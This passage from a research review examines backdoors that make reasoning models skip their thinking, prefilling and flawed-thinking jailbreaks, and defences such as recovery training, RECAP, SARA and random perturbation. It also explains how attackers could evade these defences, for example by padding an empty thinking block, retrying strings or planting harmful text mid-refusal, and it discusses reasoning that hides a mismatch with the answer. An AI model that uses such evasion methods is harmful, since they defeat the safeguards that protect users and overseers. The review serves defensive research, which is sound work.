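Zhu and colleagues didn't test this hypothesis. Another possible explanation is that backdoored replies are so short that the model finishes before it can reopen its thinking. But in their tests on the undefended model, optimised strings shortened MATH-500 replies by 90%, while the default backdoor shortened them by 82%. Recovery training worked better against the optimised strings, even though they produced shorter replies, so length alone doesn't seem to explain the difference.

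A researcher could test the hypothesis by adding the trigger to the questions in some recovery samples. If the model then recovered, the missing trigger would be the likely problem. If it still skipped its thinking, the habit itself would be hard to change. A defender doesn't normally know the trigger, so recovery samples with many unrelated phrases added to the questions would also be worth trying.

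*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) offers a loose parallel from models that find documents for a search system. It tests a defence that plants a second, harmless backdoor and then trains the model to forget it. This removed the second backdoor but not the original. Fine-tuning on 27,500 clean examples also left a large gap between the model's performance with and without the trigger. These models select documents instead of writing text, so the result shows only that removing one learned association needn't remove another.

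### Other defences in the same paper

Zhu and colleagues tried four existing defences besides their own:

| Attack | Defence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Recovery training | Skipped thinking in 98.2% of cases |
| Backdoor | Fine-tuning on 50 clean examples | Skipped thinking almost unchanged |
| Backdoor | Input filtering | Detected most random-token triggers but only 7% of natural-phrase triggers |
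| Backdoor | Backdoor detection | No reliable detection across 24 poisoned models |
| Optimised strings | Recovery training | Skipped thinking in 76.8% of cases |
| Optimised strings | Random perturbation | Skipped thinking in 14.2% to 84.6% of cases |

The failure of clean fine-tuning isn't surprising, because the 400 examples that planted the backdoor already included 240 ordinary ones with normal thinking. Another 50 such examples mostly repeat what the model already does when the trigger is absent, so training on them is unlikely to change it much. In the February 2025 version of the paper, Zhu and colleagues took the result as a sign that this backdoor is more deeply embedded than traditional ones. The later version specifies that the comparison is with image-recognition networks, where this kind of fine-tuning often works. The difference could therefore come from the type of model or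 the small number of examples.

The input filter, ONION, removes words one at a time and checks how much more predictable the remaining text becomes. Random tokens stand out in this test, but a natural phrase at the end of a question doesn't.

The backdoor detector, BAIT, examines the model instead of its inputs, looking for abnormal causal relationships between the tokens in the model's output. Zhu and colleagues suggest that it failed because the backdoor removes the thinking but leaves a normal-looking answer.

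An empty thinking block is easy to detect. If a model is supposed to think about every question, the software around it could count the tokens between S and E and warn the user when there are none. This check wouldn't require knowing the trigger. Zhu and colleagues don't report trying it. It would be less useful for models with a no-thinking mode, and an attacker could get around it by training the model to write a few meaningless words between the tags.

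### Random perturbation

Random perturbation did much better than recovery training against optimised strings, although one version of it was weak. Zhu and colleagues used SmoothLLM, which makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters in each copy at random, and combines the model's replies. They made ten copies of each prompt and changed 2% or 5% of the characters. These are the resulting rates of skipped thinking for the two smallest DeepSeek-R1 models:

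| Change to the prompt | 1.5B, 2% changed | 1.5B, 5% changed | 7B, 2% changed | 7B, 5% changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Scattered insertions | 31.3% | 14.2% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Scattered replacements | 29.4% | 25.5% | 9.4% | 6.2% |
| One replaced block | 84.6% | 73.0% | 22.5% | 9.2% |

Scattered changes reduced skipped thinking on the smallest model to between 14.2% and 31.3%, compared with 76.8% after recovery training. Replacing a single block of text was about as effective as recovery training. Every kind of change worked better on the larger model, which is another reason not to generalise from recovery training on one model.

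Perturbation probably works because an optimised string depends on its exact tokens, and changing one character can change several of them. Suppose a 200-character question is followed by a 50-character string. If each character has a 5% chance of being replaced, the chance of changing at least one in the string is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A randomly placed block of 12 characters would overlap the string only about 21% of the time. This lower chance of overlap could explain why block replacement did so little for the smallest model, but not why it worked well on the larger one.

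The main drawback is that the model has to write ten replies to every question. The smallest model normally averages 3,760 tokens on a MATH-500 problem, so ten replies would take nearly 38,000. Recovery training only has to be done once. Planting the backdoor in this model took five minutes on one consumer graphics card, and recovery training on a similar number of examples should need about the same time and hardware.

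Much of the extra computation that perturbation requires may be avoidable. An empty thinking block appears within the first few tokens, so the software could start ten replies, stop the ones that skip their thinking, and finish just one of the rest.

More seriously, random changes can alter the question. Changing 5% of a 200-character mathematics problem alters ten characters, and if one is a digit, the correct answer may change. Zhu and colleagues report how often the model skipped its thinking after these changes, but not how often it solved the original problem.

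Perturbing the user's text also can't undo an altered template, because the template adds its empty block separately. But recovery training had some effect on both attacks.

### Newer ways to remove backdoors

Most recent work on backdoors in reasoning models deals with triggers that corrupt the thinking rather than remove it. The survey *Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) treats skipped thinking as a separate category, in which the trigger leads directly to the behaviour. Defences that look for errors in the model's thinking have nothing to examine in these cases. According to the survey, general backdoor defences such as ONION are insufficient for attacks on reasoning.

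Xue, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Purity*, used reinforcement learning against attacks that put examples of faulty reasoning in the prompt. They rewarded the model for answering correctly, flagging the trigger and marking the harmful steps. On GSM8K, the attack lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 85.8% to 21.8%, and the training raised it to 24.5%. The share of the lost accuracy that the model regained was

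(24.5 − 21.8) / (85.8 − 21.8) ≈ 0.04,

or about 4%. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, accuracy under attack fell to 15.1%. Simply rewarding accuracy may therefore be a poor way to restore skipped thinking too, particularly if the training questions don't contain the trigger.

Truong and Le (2026), in *Critical-CoT*, had far more success by fine-tuning models on questions with suspicious phrases added. They used about 50 different trigger phrases. In each training reply, the model identifies the trigger, says it will ignore it, and solves the problem normally. A second stage uses DPO to make the model prefer these replies to corrupted ones and, when a question is clean, prefer ordinary replies to false alarms.

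The method was tested on backdoors that make a model add a false step to its reasoning. When an attacker had planted the backdoor by fine-tuning, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-14B added the false step in 98% to 99% of replies. After the defence, they did so in less than 1%, even though the defensive training data didn't include the test triggers. In one experiment, the defence's first stage alone caused false alarms on 13.4% of clean questions, and adding the DPO stage reduced this to 1.0%.

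These results make it more plausible that recovery samples with many different triggers could work against an unknown trigger. But the model in *Critical-CoT* looks for triggers during its thinking, and a backdoor that closes the thinking block immediately would prevent that. The training might still help, because it pairs triggered questions with replies that contain thinking. Both test triggers were also conspicuous, so the results may not carry over to a natural phrase like the one that ONION usually missed.

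Another approach is to find the trigger first. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked a poisoned model to guess its own trigger, then added each guess to other prompts to see whether it caused the unwanted behaviour. Reinforcement learning rewarded guesses that worked, with a bonus for short ones. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on prompts containing the best guesses, paired with proper replies. Across five backdoors, the attack success rate fell from 54–100% to 5.1% or less. The method sometimes had drawbacks. For example, one model's score on XSTest, which measures needless refusals, fell from 86.8% to 70.4%.

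The method requires knowing what the backdoor does, but not what triggers it. This suits skipped thinking, since a program can easily check whether a thinking block is empty. However, Shen and colleagues also reused the poisoned training data, which a developer would have but someone who downloaded the model usually wouldn't. Most of their experiments used models without a separate thinking process, and neither they nor Truong and Le tested skipped thinking.

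It may also be possible to edit a backdoor out of the weights without finding the trigger. In *Plato's Form*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) compare clean and backdoored copies of models to find typical changes that backdoors make, then suppress similar patterns in the model they want to repair. The method relies on a collection of known backdoors, so its success against skipped thinking could depend on whether the collection includes a similar one.

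### Attackers who know about the defence

Zhu and colleagues describe some of their tests as adaptive, meaning that the defender knows about the attack. In a more demanding test, the attacker would know about the defence and adapt the attack to it. Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) report in *The Attacker Moves Second* that attacks adapted in this way broke through 12 defences against jailbreaks and similar attacks, with success rates above 90% for most of them. For most of these defences, the originally reported rates were near zero.

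For optimised strings, such a test could show whether 76.8% is close to the best an attacker can do. The published search looks only for strings that produce an empty block at the start of the reply, but recovery happens later. An attacker who knew this could choose strings by their effect on the whole reply. Zhu and colleagues also don't say whether they searched for new strings after training the model or reused the old ones. If they reused them, even repeating the original search on the defended model would be informative.

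An attacker might succeed more often by trying several strings, without a better search. If each new string had an independent 76.8% chance of working on a question, at least one of two would work about 95% of the time, and at least one of three nearly 99% of the time. Repeated attempts would probably help less than this because some questions may be harder to attack than others. But a defence that lets through three quarters of single attempts offers little protection against someone who can keep trying.

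Perturbation also needs an adaptive test, because an attacker could search for strings that still work after small random changes. Such a test is less needed for recovery training against backdoors, since the existing backdoor already survives that training almost completely. It would become important if a new version of the training worked.

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) shows one way to organise such tests. A separate language model acted as the attacker in 30 scenarios, with a limited budget for each. The researchers varied the attacker's access, from full information about the system to only the system's outputs, and reported the results alongside those from a fixed set of attacks.

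A test of thinking recovery could similarly compare an attacker who doesn't know about the training, one who knows the method, and one who has the defended model's weights. Each attacker should get the same number of attempts. The test should measure accuracy as well as how often the model skips thinking, because an attacker could let the model reopen its thinking briefly and still make it answer incorrectly.

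## Training a model to return to safety after a harmful start

Researchers have tested more models for recovery from harmful text than for recovery from an empty thinking block. In 2024, Qi and colleagues trained a model on safety recovery examples. Two later methods, RECAP and SARA, use reinforcement learning to teach reasoning models to correct thinking that has started badly. Reasoning models can do this without special training, but not reliably.

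### Recovery without training

In the experiments for *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, researchers gave five DeepSeek-R1 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, four kinds of unhelpful thought:

- rambling text with no information about the problem
- thinking about an unrelated question
- thinking about a slightly altered version of the question
- thinking about the right question, with mistakes that lead to a wrong answer

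They first asked each model whether a given thought was helpful. Most models could spot the first three kinds, and larger models did better. All of them struggled to spot the fourth, which requires checking the solution.

The researchers then placed the same thoughts at the start of the model's thinking block and left it open so the model could still change course. Accuracy on mathematics, science and programming questions fell for every kind of thought, by up to 92% of its original value. Unrelated thoughts caused some of the largest drops, even though the models had identified them easily.

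Larger models did worse than smaller ones mainly when the inserted unrelated thoughts were short. With only the first 10% of each thought, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest, and two other model families showed a similar pattern. Model size made little difference when the unrelated thoughts were complete.

The researchers also read 60 replies from the largest model after short unrelated thoughts. In 16 of the 30 successful replies, the model noticed that it was working on the wrong question. In nine, it worked through the right question only in its final answer, and in five it was right by chance. In 28 of the 30 failures, it continued with the unrelated thought. The model rechecked its steps in nearly all the failures, but they were steps of the wrong problem. Counting how often a model stops to reconsider would therefore overstate how often it recovers.

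Hints helped only a little. An instruction to look for mistakes changed accuracy by −5 to +2 percentage points. Ending the inserted thought with a decision to think again raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points for incorrect thoughts and for complete thoughts about an altered question, but accuracy still reached at most about half its normal level.

Peng and colleagues found a similar effect on safety. They took the first 200 words of thinking from the smallest DeepSeek-R1 model, which was the least safe, and had other models continue it. On StrongReject, the share of safe answers fell from 57.8% to 45.1% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 72.2% to 35.1% for the 32-billion-parameter one. Thinking from the 32-billion-parameter model raised the 8-billion-parameter model's share to 71.2%. But Qwen3-4B, which gave safe answers 95.2% of the time on its own, became less safe when it continued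 either model's thinking.

### Safety recovery examples

Qi and colleagues built their training set from 256 harmful requests. For each request x, they collected a refusal r from Llama-2-7B-Chat and a harmful reply h from a jailbroken copy of the same model. A safety recovery example consists of x, the first k tokens of h, and then r. The switch from h to r is abrupt and often comes in the middle of a sentence.

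The training also included ordinary instructions, x′, paired with the model's own original replies, y′, to keep its general behaviour the same. Training minimised

0.2 × E[−log P(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ)] + 0.8 × E[−log P(y′ | x′)].

The first term masks the harmful text, so the model practises stopping without practising the harmful start.

Half of the time k was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal. Otherwise it was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100. Over ten passes through the 256 requests, the model saw about 1,280 harmful openings, or roughly 13 of each length. This small amount of training had a large effect on prefilling attacks:

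| Harmful tokens prefilled | Harmful output before | Harmful output after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The test used new requests, and its harmful openings came from a different model, so the trained model hadn't just memorised its examples. However, all four opening lengths were within the range used in training. Divergence from the base model also rose at later positions, as expected if the training had deepened the alignment.

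These results are now mainly of historical interest, because they come from one small 2023 model without a separate thinking process. Meta's safety training data wasn't public, so Qi and colleagues had to start from a model that Meta had already aligned. They couldn't test what would happen if a developer included recovery examples from the beginning.

### Reinforcement learning from flawed thinking

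Peng and colleagues designed RECAP because, in ordinary reinforcement learning, a model practises only with thinking that it started itself. RECAP inserts flawed thinking from another model.

For each harmful request, a DeepSeek-R1 model with 7 billion parameters wrote five pieces of thinking. The researchers kept one that a safety classifier labelled unsafe, if there was one, and used its first 500 words as the flawed opening. For harmless requests that models tend to refuse, they used thinking from the same model after fine-tuning it to refuse too readily. Half of the harmful and harmless requests had a flawed opening, but none of the mathematics problems did, so about 1,000 of the 5,000 training prompts had one.

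The model being trained then writes 16 continuations for each prompt. Each continuation i has an advantage Aᵢ, which is positive if its reward is above the average for that prompt. Let ρᵢₜ be the probability of its token t under the new weights divided by the probability under the old weights. Training maximises the average, over all tokens after the inserted text, of

min(ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 0.8, 1.28) Aᵢ).

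The clip function limits ρᵢₜ to between 0.8 and 1.28. When Aᵢ is positive, making a token more than 1.28 times as likely as before brings no further gain, and the same is true of making it less than 0.8 times as likely when Aᵢ is negative. This keeps individual updates from changing the model too much.

The table shows the percentage of safe answers from the two DeepSeek-R1 models that Peng and colleagues trained. "Ordinary RL" means the same reinforcement learning without flawed openings.

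| Test | 8B, original | 8B, ordinary RL | 8B, RECAP | 14B, original | 14B, ordinary RL | 14B, RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 57.8 | 96.8 | 99.7 | 68.7 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| StrongReject with flawed thinking | 45.1 | 79.2 | 98.7 | 49.2 | 80.5 | 98.1 |
| WildJailbreak | 24.4 | 72.9 | 88.8 | 34.4 | 77.6 | 91.7 |
| Fortress | 60.8 | 68.9 | 86.8 | 57.9 | 67.9 | 80.2 |

On openly harmful requests, ordinary reinforcement learning did almost as well as RECAP unless the researchers inserted flawed thinking. The results on two sets of jailbreaks, WildJailbreak and Fortress, are more informative about transfer, because RECAP helped considerably there even without inserted thinking.

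Peng and colleagues also varied the share of harmful requests with flawed openings, in a smaller experiment on the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Share with flawed openings | Safe on StrongReject with flawed thinking | Safe on WildJailbreak | Helpful on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.5% | 69.2% | 90.4% |
| 25% | 95.2% | 67.2% | 96.0% |
| 50% | 96.5% | 79.3% | 92.0% |
| 75% | 96.8% | 85.8% | 91.2% |
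| 100% | 97.4% | 80.4% | 89.8% |

When the test also inserted flawed thinking, training on a larger share of samples with flawed openings always improved safety. Without inserted thinking, safety was highest when 75% of the training samples had flawed openings. Peng and colleagues suggest that at 100% the model no longer learns to begin safe thinking by itself, which is also a reason to include normal samples in thinking recovery alignment.

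The openings also had to be unsafe. The model gave safe answers to 89.5% of WildJailbreak prompts when trained with unsafe thinking inserted, compared with 63.4% with no inserted thinking and 33.9% with safe thinking inserted. The model could earn its reward by following the safe opening, so it didn't learn to correct unsafe thinking.

This adds to the concern that the partial answers in thinking recovery alignment don't teach a model to question what it has already written, since most of them are presumably correct. The comparison is only suggestive, because RECAP uses reinforcement learning and Zhu and colleagues used supervised examples.

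### Rewarding the thinking as well as the answer

RECAP scores only the final answer, and a safe answer can follow unsafe thinking. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) calls a mismatch between the two "deceptive safety alignment". The paper counts thinking as safe if the model recognises in at least one sentence that the request is harmful and therefore refuses or changes course, or if a classifier finds nothing harmful in the thinking as a whole.

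Flawed openings often produced mismatches, though the effect varied by model. On StrongReject, they raised the mismatch rate from 2.6% to 33.2% for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen3, but only from 0% to 1.6% for gpt-oss-20b. The rate for the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model stayed at about 26%.

"Deceptive" is too strong a word for what these measurements show. A model that still gives a safe answer after an attacker has written the start of its thinking has partly resisted the attack. A low mismatch rate doesn't show that a model is safe either, since harmful thinking followed by a harmful answer counts as consistent. Thinking also counts as safe if it contains one good sentence, even if it describes a harmful method in detail before rejecting it. Struppek and colleagues would have counted such a reply as a success for the attacker.

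Zhou and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity just after the start tag with their activity after an empty thinking block. In all three models they examined, harmful and harmless requests were much easier to tell apart after the empty block. They attribute this difference to training that rewards only final answers. But two of the three were DeepSeek models trained to imitate a larger model's replies, so that reward could have affected them only indirectly.

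Their training method, SARA, gives a reply to a harmful request the reward

R = ½ × R_thinking × R_awareness + ½ × R_answer.

R_thinking and R_answer are a classifier's safety scores, from 0 to 1, for the two parts of the reply. R_awareness depends on how early the model recognises the harm and acts on it. If the thinking has N sentences, k of which come before the first such sentence, then

R_awareness = 1 − k/N.

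If there is no such sentence, R_awareness is 0.

If the model writes ten sentences of thinking and first recognises the harm in the third, R_awareness is 0.8. If R_thinking is 0.9 and R_answer is 1, the total reward is ½ × 0.9 × 0.8 + ½ = 0.86. If the model gave the same safe answer but never recognised the harm, the total reward would be 0.5. A reward based only on the answer would be 1 in both cases.

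Zhou and colleagues trained two models on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, half of them with flawed openings. For harmless requests, the reward depended only on how helpful the answer was. They also trained both models with RECAP on the same requests. These are the results on StrongReject with flawed openings:

| Model | Training | Thinking recognises harm | Answer is safe | Thinking and answer agree |
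|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | None | 53.4% | 87.9% | 66.8% |
| 8B | RECAP | 57.8% | 99.4% | 70.9% |
| 8B | SARA | 75.1% | 97.4% | 85.3% |
| 14B | None | 32.9% | 53.7% | 74.4% |
| 14B | RECAP | 70.9% | 99.0% | 80.5% |
| 14B | SARA | 77.0% | 95.9% | 84.7% |

SARA improved the thinking, but its answers were slightly less safe than RECAP's. Out of 313 requests, the smaller model gave about 2 harmful answers with RECAP and 8 with SARA, and the larger model gave 3 and 13. RECAP would be the safer choice on this test if users see only the answers, but SARA has more to offer where they can also read the thinking.

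A simpler reward may avoid the trade-off. When Zhou and colleagues rewarded only R_thinking, the smaller model's thinking and answers agreed 84.4% of the time, almost as often as with SARA, and 99.4% of its answers were safe. The main difference was that the model explicitly recognised harm in its thinking less often, in 64.2% of replies instead of 75.1%.

The automated judging of the models' thinking was fairly reliable. On 100 replies from the larger model, it agreed with the majority of three human judges 92% of the time on whether there was a mismatch and of which kind. Two language models not used in the training also rated SARA's thinking as recognising harm more often than RECAP's after flawed openings.

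A model might still learn to write safe-looking thinking that has little to do with its answer. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' thinking became obfuscated under training pressure, but they don't report a test for this in SARA.

Their experiments also only partly support RECAP's central idea. After reinforcement learning without flawed openings, the smaller model gave safe answers to 99.8% of StrongReject requests when given flawed thinking, which left almost no room for improvement. Training with flawed openings raised the larger model's figure from 92.7% to 99.0%. Peng and colleagues had reported a much larger rise for the same model, from 80.5% to 98.1%. The two groups used different openings, judges and training settings, any of which could explain the difference.

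Training on flawed openings also made the SARA models less likely to recognise harm in their thinking when given ordinary harmful requests. The smaller model did so 89.0% of the time without this training and 72.8% with it, while the larger model's rate fell from 90.2% to 80.4%. Thinking recovery alignment could have a similar side effect on ordinary questions.

### What each method restores

Safety recovery examples train a model to return to a refusal, without explaining why the reply has changed direction. RECAP trains it to return to a suitable answer, whether that means refusing or helping, and SARA also rewards thinking that supports a refusal. Thinking recovery alignment trains the model to restore its thinking process, whatever that process contains and whatever answer follows.

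A model that reliably recovers from a harmful start by refusing may not reliably recover from skipped thinking, because refusing takes far less work than solving a difficult mathematics problem.

Peng and colleagues ran the closest test to skipped thinking. They replaced the whole thinking process with harmful text and closed the block, so the model had to go straight to its answer. Without reopening the block, the two RECAP models still gave safe answers to 98.1% and 96.5% of StrongReject requests, compared with 70.3% and 73.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning. An empty block would contain no harmful text to overcome, but no useful thinking either. Neither Peng and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues report testing their trained models with an empty block.

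Reopening a thinking block resembles an older method called Backtracking, in which a model writes a special reset token and starts again. Peng and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model this way, using supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When flawed thinking was inserted, the model gave safe answers to 67.5% of StrongReject requests, compared with 79.2% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Teaching a model to restart therefore doesn't ensure that it restarts when it should, though the difference in training methods may also have contributed to the lower score.

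A reward like SARA's could help train thinking recovery, since RECAP's gives a model no incentive to reopen an empty thinking block. Under SARA's formula, a reply without thinking would receive at most half the maximum reward on a harmful request. The formula would need a special rule for such replies, because k/N is undefined when N is 0. For mathematics, a developer would need a different score for the thinking, perhaps based on whether its steps are correct.

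### Attacks outside the training

All three methods reduced harmful output under some attacks that their training didn't include. The RECAP and SARA results in this table are for 8-billion-parameter models:

| Method | Attack | Harmful output, original model | Harmful output, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety recovery examples | Optimised strings, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Safety recovery examples | Optimised strings, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
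| Safety recovery examples | Altered sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| RECAP | Optimised strings, AdvBench | 69.8% | 11.9% |
| RECAP | Requests disguised as code | 70.2% | 15.2% |
| RECAP | Reworded requests in harmless scenarios | 72.1% | 16.0% |
| SARA | Sixteen examples in the prompt | 4.5% | 0.8% |
| SARA | H-CoT, which targets safety reasoning | 84.0% | 48.0% |

The rates aren't directly comparable between methods, because the models, prompts and judges differed. Ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for much of RECAP's improvement. By itself, it lowered the rate of harmful output elicited by optimised strings to 29.0%, achieving about 70% of the total reduction.

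Zhou and colleagues found that SARA, which rewards the thinking directly, was hardly better than RECAP against H-CoT, an attack on the thinking. Harmful output was 48% with SARA and 50% with RECAP for the smaller model, and 44% with both for the larger one.

To test training on safety recovery examples, Qi and colleagues searched for new attack strings on each model, including the trained one. But they searched only for strings that made the model start its answer willingly, and the trained model had learned to turn back to safety after such a start. An attacker who knew about the training might therefore do better.

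Peng and colleagues tested RECAP against an attacker who knew that the model might correct itself. The attacker inserted flawed thinking, let the model reply, told it to start over and inserted the flawed thinking again. After three rounds, the RECAP-trained model gave safe answers 97.4% of the time, compared with 69.7% for a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

Later fine-tuning was a harder test. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned both the original Llama model and the one trained on safety recovery examples:

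| Later fine-tuning data | Harmful output, original model | Harmful output, with recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Examples of absolute obedience | 79.5% | 53.9% |
| Backdoor, trigger present | 90.9% | 80.0% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% |

Recovery training protected well against accidental damage from harmless data, but much less well against deliberate attacks. Protecting the first five tokens during fine-tuning worked far better on the harmful examples, with a harmful output rate of 4.6%. Combining the two methods didn't consistently improve results.

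In the backdoor experiment, the recovery training came before the poisoned data, so the experiment tested prevention rather than removal. The backdoor still worked most of the time. If skipped thinking behaves the same way, doing thinking recovery alignment before an attacker plants a backdoor wouldn't help much either.

### The cost in usefulness

Training on safety recovery examples made the Llama model slightly worse at following general instructions. Judges preferred the original model's replies to those of an older OpenAI model 51.8% of the time, compared with 49.5% for the trained model. This comparison doesn't measure whether the trained model refused more harmless requests that sound dangerous.

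RECAP also trains against needless refusals. On XSTest, ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's share of helpful answers from 90.4% to 78.0%, while RECAP raised it to 91.9%. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the share was 96.8% with either method. On MATH-500, RECAP scored higher than ordinary reinforcement learning by 1.4 points for the smaller model and 1.2 for the larger. The smaller model's apparent gain on AIME, from 66.7% to 70.0%, is equivalent to solving one more problem out of 30.

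SARA's effect on helpfulness differed between the two models. On OR-Bench-hard, a set of harmless requests that models often refuse, it raised the smaller model's share of helpful answers from 67.6% to 91.2%, while RECAP left it almost unchanged. With SARA, the larger model's share fell from 97.8% to 96.8%. The reward for thinking doesn't apply to harmless requests, so it could have caused the smaller model's improvement only indirectly. Scores on primary-school mathematics and general knowledge changed by less than one point for both models.

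Recovering can also make replies longer. Peng and colleagues report similar overall lengths for RECAP and ordinary reinforcement learning. This is true for mathematics, but on StrongReject the larger model's average reply grew from 371 tokens to 554, mostly because its final answers were longer.

The computing power needed depends heavily on the training set-up. Peng and colleagues used 32 data-centre graphics processors to train the smaller RECAP model. Zhou and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights and needed about five processor-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model.

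## Whether safety must hold at every point in the output

Safety recovery examples teach a model to return to a safe response after a harmful opening, but a reply can also begin safely and become harmful later. Some researchers therefore want models to recover from harmful text at any position, or software to check the reply as the model writes it. Others think a well-protected decision near the beginning can prevent most harmful output.

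### Harmful text in the middle of a refusal

Lyu and colleagues tested what happens when harmful text appears inside a refusal. For each harmful request x, they took the first i tokens of a refusal r, added the first k tokens of a harmful reply h, and let the model continue from

x, r₁, …, rᵢ, h₁, …, hₖ.

The attack inserts a harmful passage at a randomly chosen position i in the model's reply. Prefilling a harmful opening is the special case in which i is 0. On Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B, the attack succeeded for more than 75% of HEx-PHI instructions, and longer harmful passages generally worked better. Even 10 harmful tokens could redirect a reply that had been refusing for some time. Autoregressive consistency predicts this, since the most recent text is harmful.

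Lyu and colleagues conclude that deeper alignment helps but is incomplete. Their experiment shows that depth isn't enough if the word refers to how long a refusal continues. But Qi and colleagues meant a model's ability to recover from harmful text, and in that sense the experiment extends their goal from the start of the reply to every position.

The attack needs the same access as prefilling, since someone has to write part of the model's reply. But *No, of Course I Can!* (Kazdan, Puri and colleagues, 2026) showed that harmful fine-tuning can also act beyond the first tokens, so defences that guard only the opening can miss it.

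### Training on the worst position

Lyu and colleagues call their defence adversarial safety alignment. An inner step finds the point from which the current model is most likely to continue harmfully, and an outer step trains the model to refuse from that point. In symbols, training minimises

E[−log P(r | τ\*)], where τ\* is the candidate τ with the largest Φ(τ).

Each candidate τ is a request followed by part of a refusal and a harmful passage. Φ measures how strongly the model prefers to continue the harmful passage:

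Φ(τ) = H(τ) − R(τ).

H is the average log probability of the next n tokens of the harmful reply. R is the average log probability of a short refusal opening, using whichever of four openings is most likely under the model.

Here is a made-up example with three candidates:

| Position of the harmful passage | H | R | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 5 tokens of refusal | −1.2 | −2.0 | 0.8 |
| After 30 tokens of refusal | −0.9 | −2.6 | 1.7 |
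| After 80 tokens of refusal | −1.5 | −1.1 | −0.4 |

The inner step picks the second candidate, where the model gives the harmful tokens a typical probability of 41% (e⁻⁰·⁹) and the tokens of the most likely refusal only 7%. The outer step then makes the complete refusal r more likely from that point.

Searching every possible position would take too long, so the researchers tried 32 random positions for each example, always with 50 harmful tokens. At each position they scored one harmful continuation and four refusals, for a total of 160 scores per example. They used the 256 harmful requests from Qi and colleagues' training set and gave equal weight to ordinary instructions.

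For comparison, they trained other copies on 50-token harmful openings followed by refusals. On Llama-2 they also trained a copy on ordinary refusals. The table shows how often each attack succeeded with 25 or 100 harmful tokens:

| Model | Training | Inside a refusal, 25 | Inside a refusal, 100 | Prefilled, 25 | Prefilled, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Ordinary refusals | 76.6% | 85.8% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
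| Llama-2-7B | Harmful openings | 18.4% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | Worst positions | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 21.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful openings | 18.3% | 35.3% | 1.3% | 29.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Worst positions | 1.9% | 10.4% | 1.6% | 23.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Harmful openings | 13.2% | 24.8% | 7.1% | 22.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Worst positions | 0.3% | 6.6% | 13.8% | 29.2% |

Training on the worst positions was clearly better than training on openings when the harmful text came inside a refusal. Against prefilling, it did slightly worse on Llama-2, worse at every prefill length on Gemma-2, and better on Llama-3.1 when the prefill was long. With 100 tokens prefilled, every version still failed on at least a fifth of requests.

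On Llama-2, training on harmful openings removed about three quarters of the successful attacks that placed 25 harmful tokens inside a refusal. Lyu and colleagues say that this training transfers poorly to such attacks, which seems too harsh. It might have removed more of them if the openings had varied in length, as in Qi and colleagues' original method.

The way the researchers counted successful attacks also favours their defence. They counted an attack as successful if none of a list of refusal phrases appeared in the next 50 tokens. The defence trains the model to begin a refusal again from its first word, so a well-trained model produces one of these phrases almost immediately. If a model stopped helping in some other way, the attack would still count as successful, and the researchers did not check whether the text was harmful.

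A simpler explanation may also be that the defended models did so well inside a refusal because the earlier refusal was still in the text and they had learned to go back to it. A prefilled reply contains no earlier refusal, which would explain why the same Llama-2 model failed on 21.2% of requests with 100 tokens prefilled but on only 5.9% when those tokens followed part of a refusal. Replacing the earlier refusal with neutral text would test this explanation.

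The training also helped against attacks that use only the prompt. Optimised strings produced harmful output for 34.5% of requests to the original Llama-2 model and 2.5% of requests to the defended one. The researchers didn't run this test on the copy trained on harmful openings, so the result doesn't show that the choice of position mattered. They present the method as a first step and report no test of whether it causes needless refusals.

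### Other evidence that depth helps

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much training suppresses each token yₜ of a harmful reply:

δ(t) = log P_unaligned(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log P_aligned(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Between positions 20 and 100, δ averaged 3.3 with the baseline training and 9.0 with the proposed method. With natural logarithms, a typical harmful token became about 27 times less likely under the baseline and about 8,100 times less likely under the proposed method. Models trained with the proposed method also resisted prefilling better. However, δ doesn't show what the model writes instead, and it is measured along a reply that is harmful from the start, so it can't show what would happen in the middle of a refusal.

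*SAVeR²* treats depth as an explicit goal. Its training changed the model's predictions throughout replies to safety-related requests but changed them very little on general ones. This is good evidence that training can change predictions at later tokens without altering the model's behaviour everywhere, but it is not good evidence that those later changes make the model safer.

In diffusion language models, "early" can mean early in the generation process or early in the text. Wang and colleagues found that refusal phrases were concentrated in the first 8% of generation steps and the first 2% to 8% of text positions. A defence that protects only the opening words of a reply would not account for the order in which the model writes them.

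### Checking the reply as the model writes it

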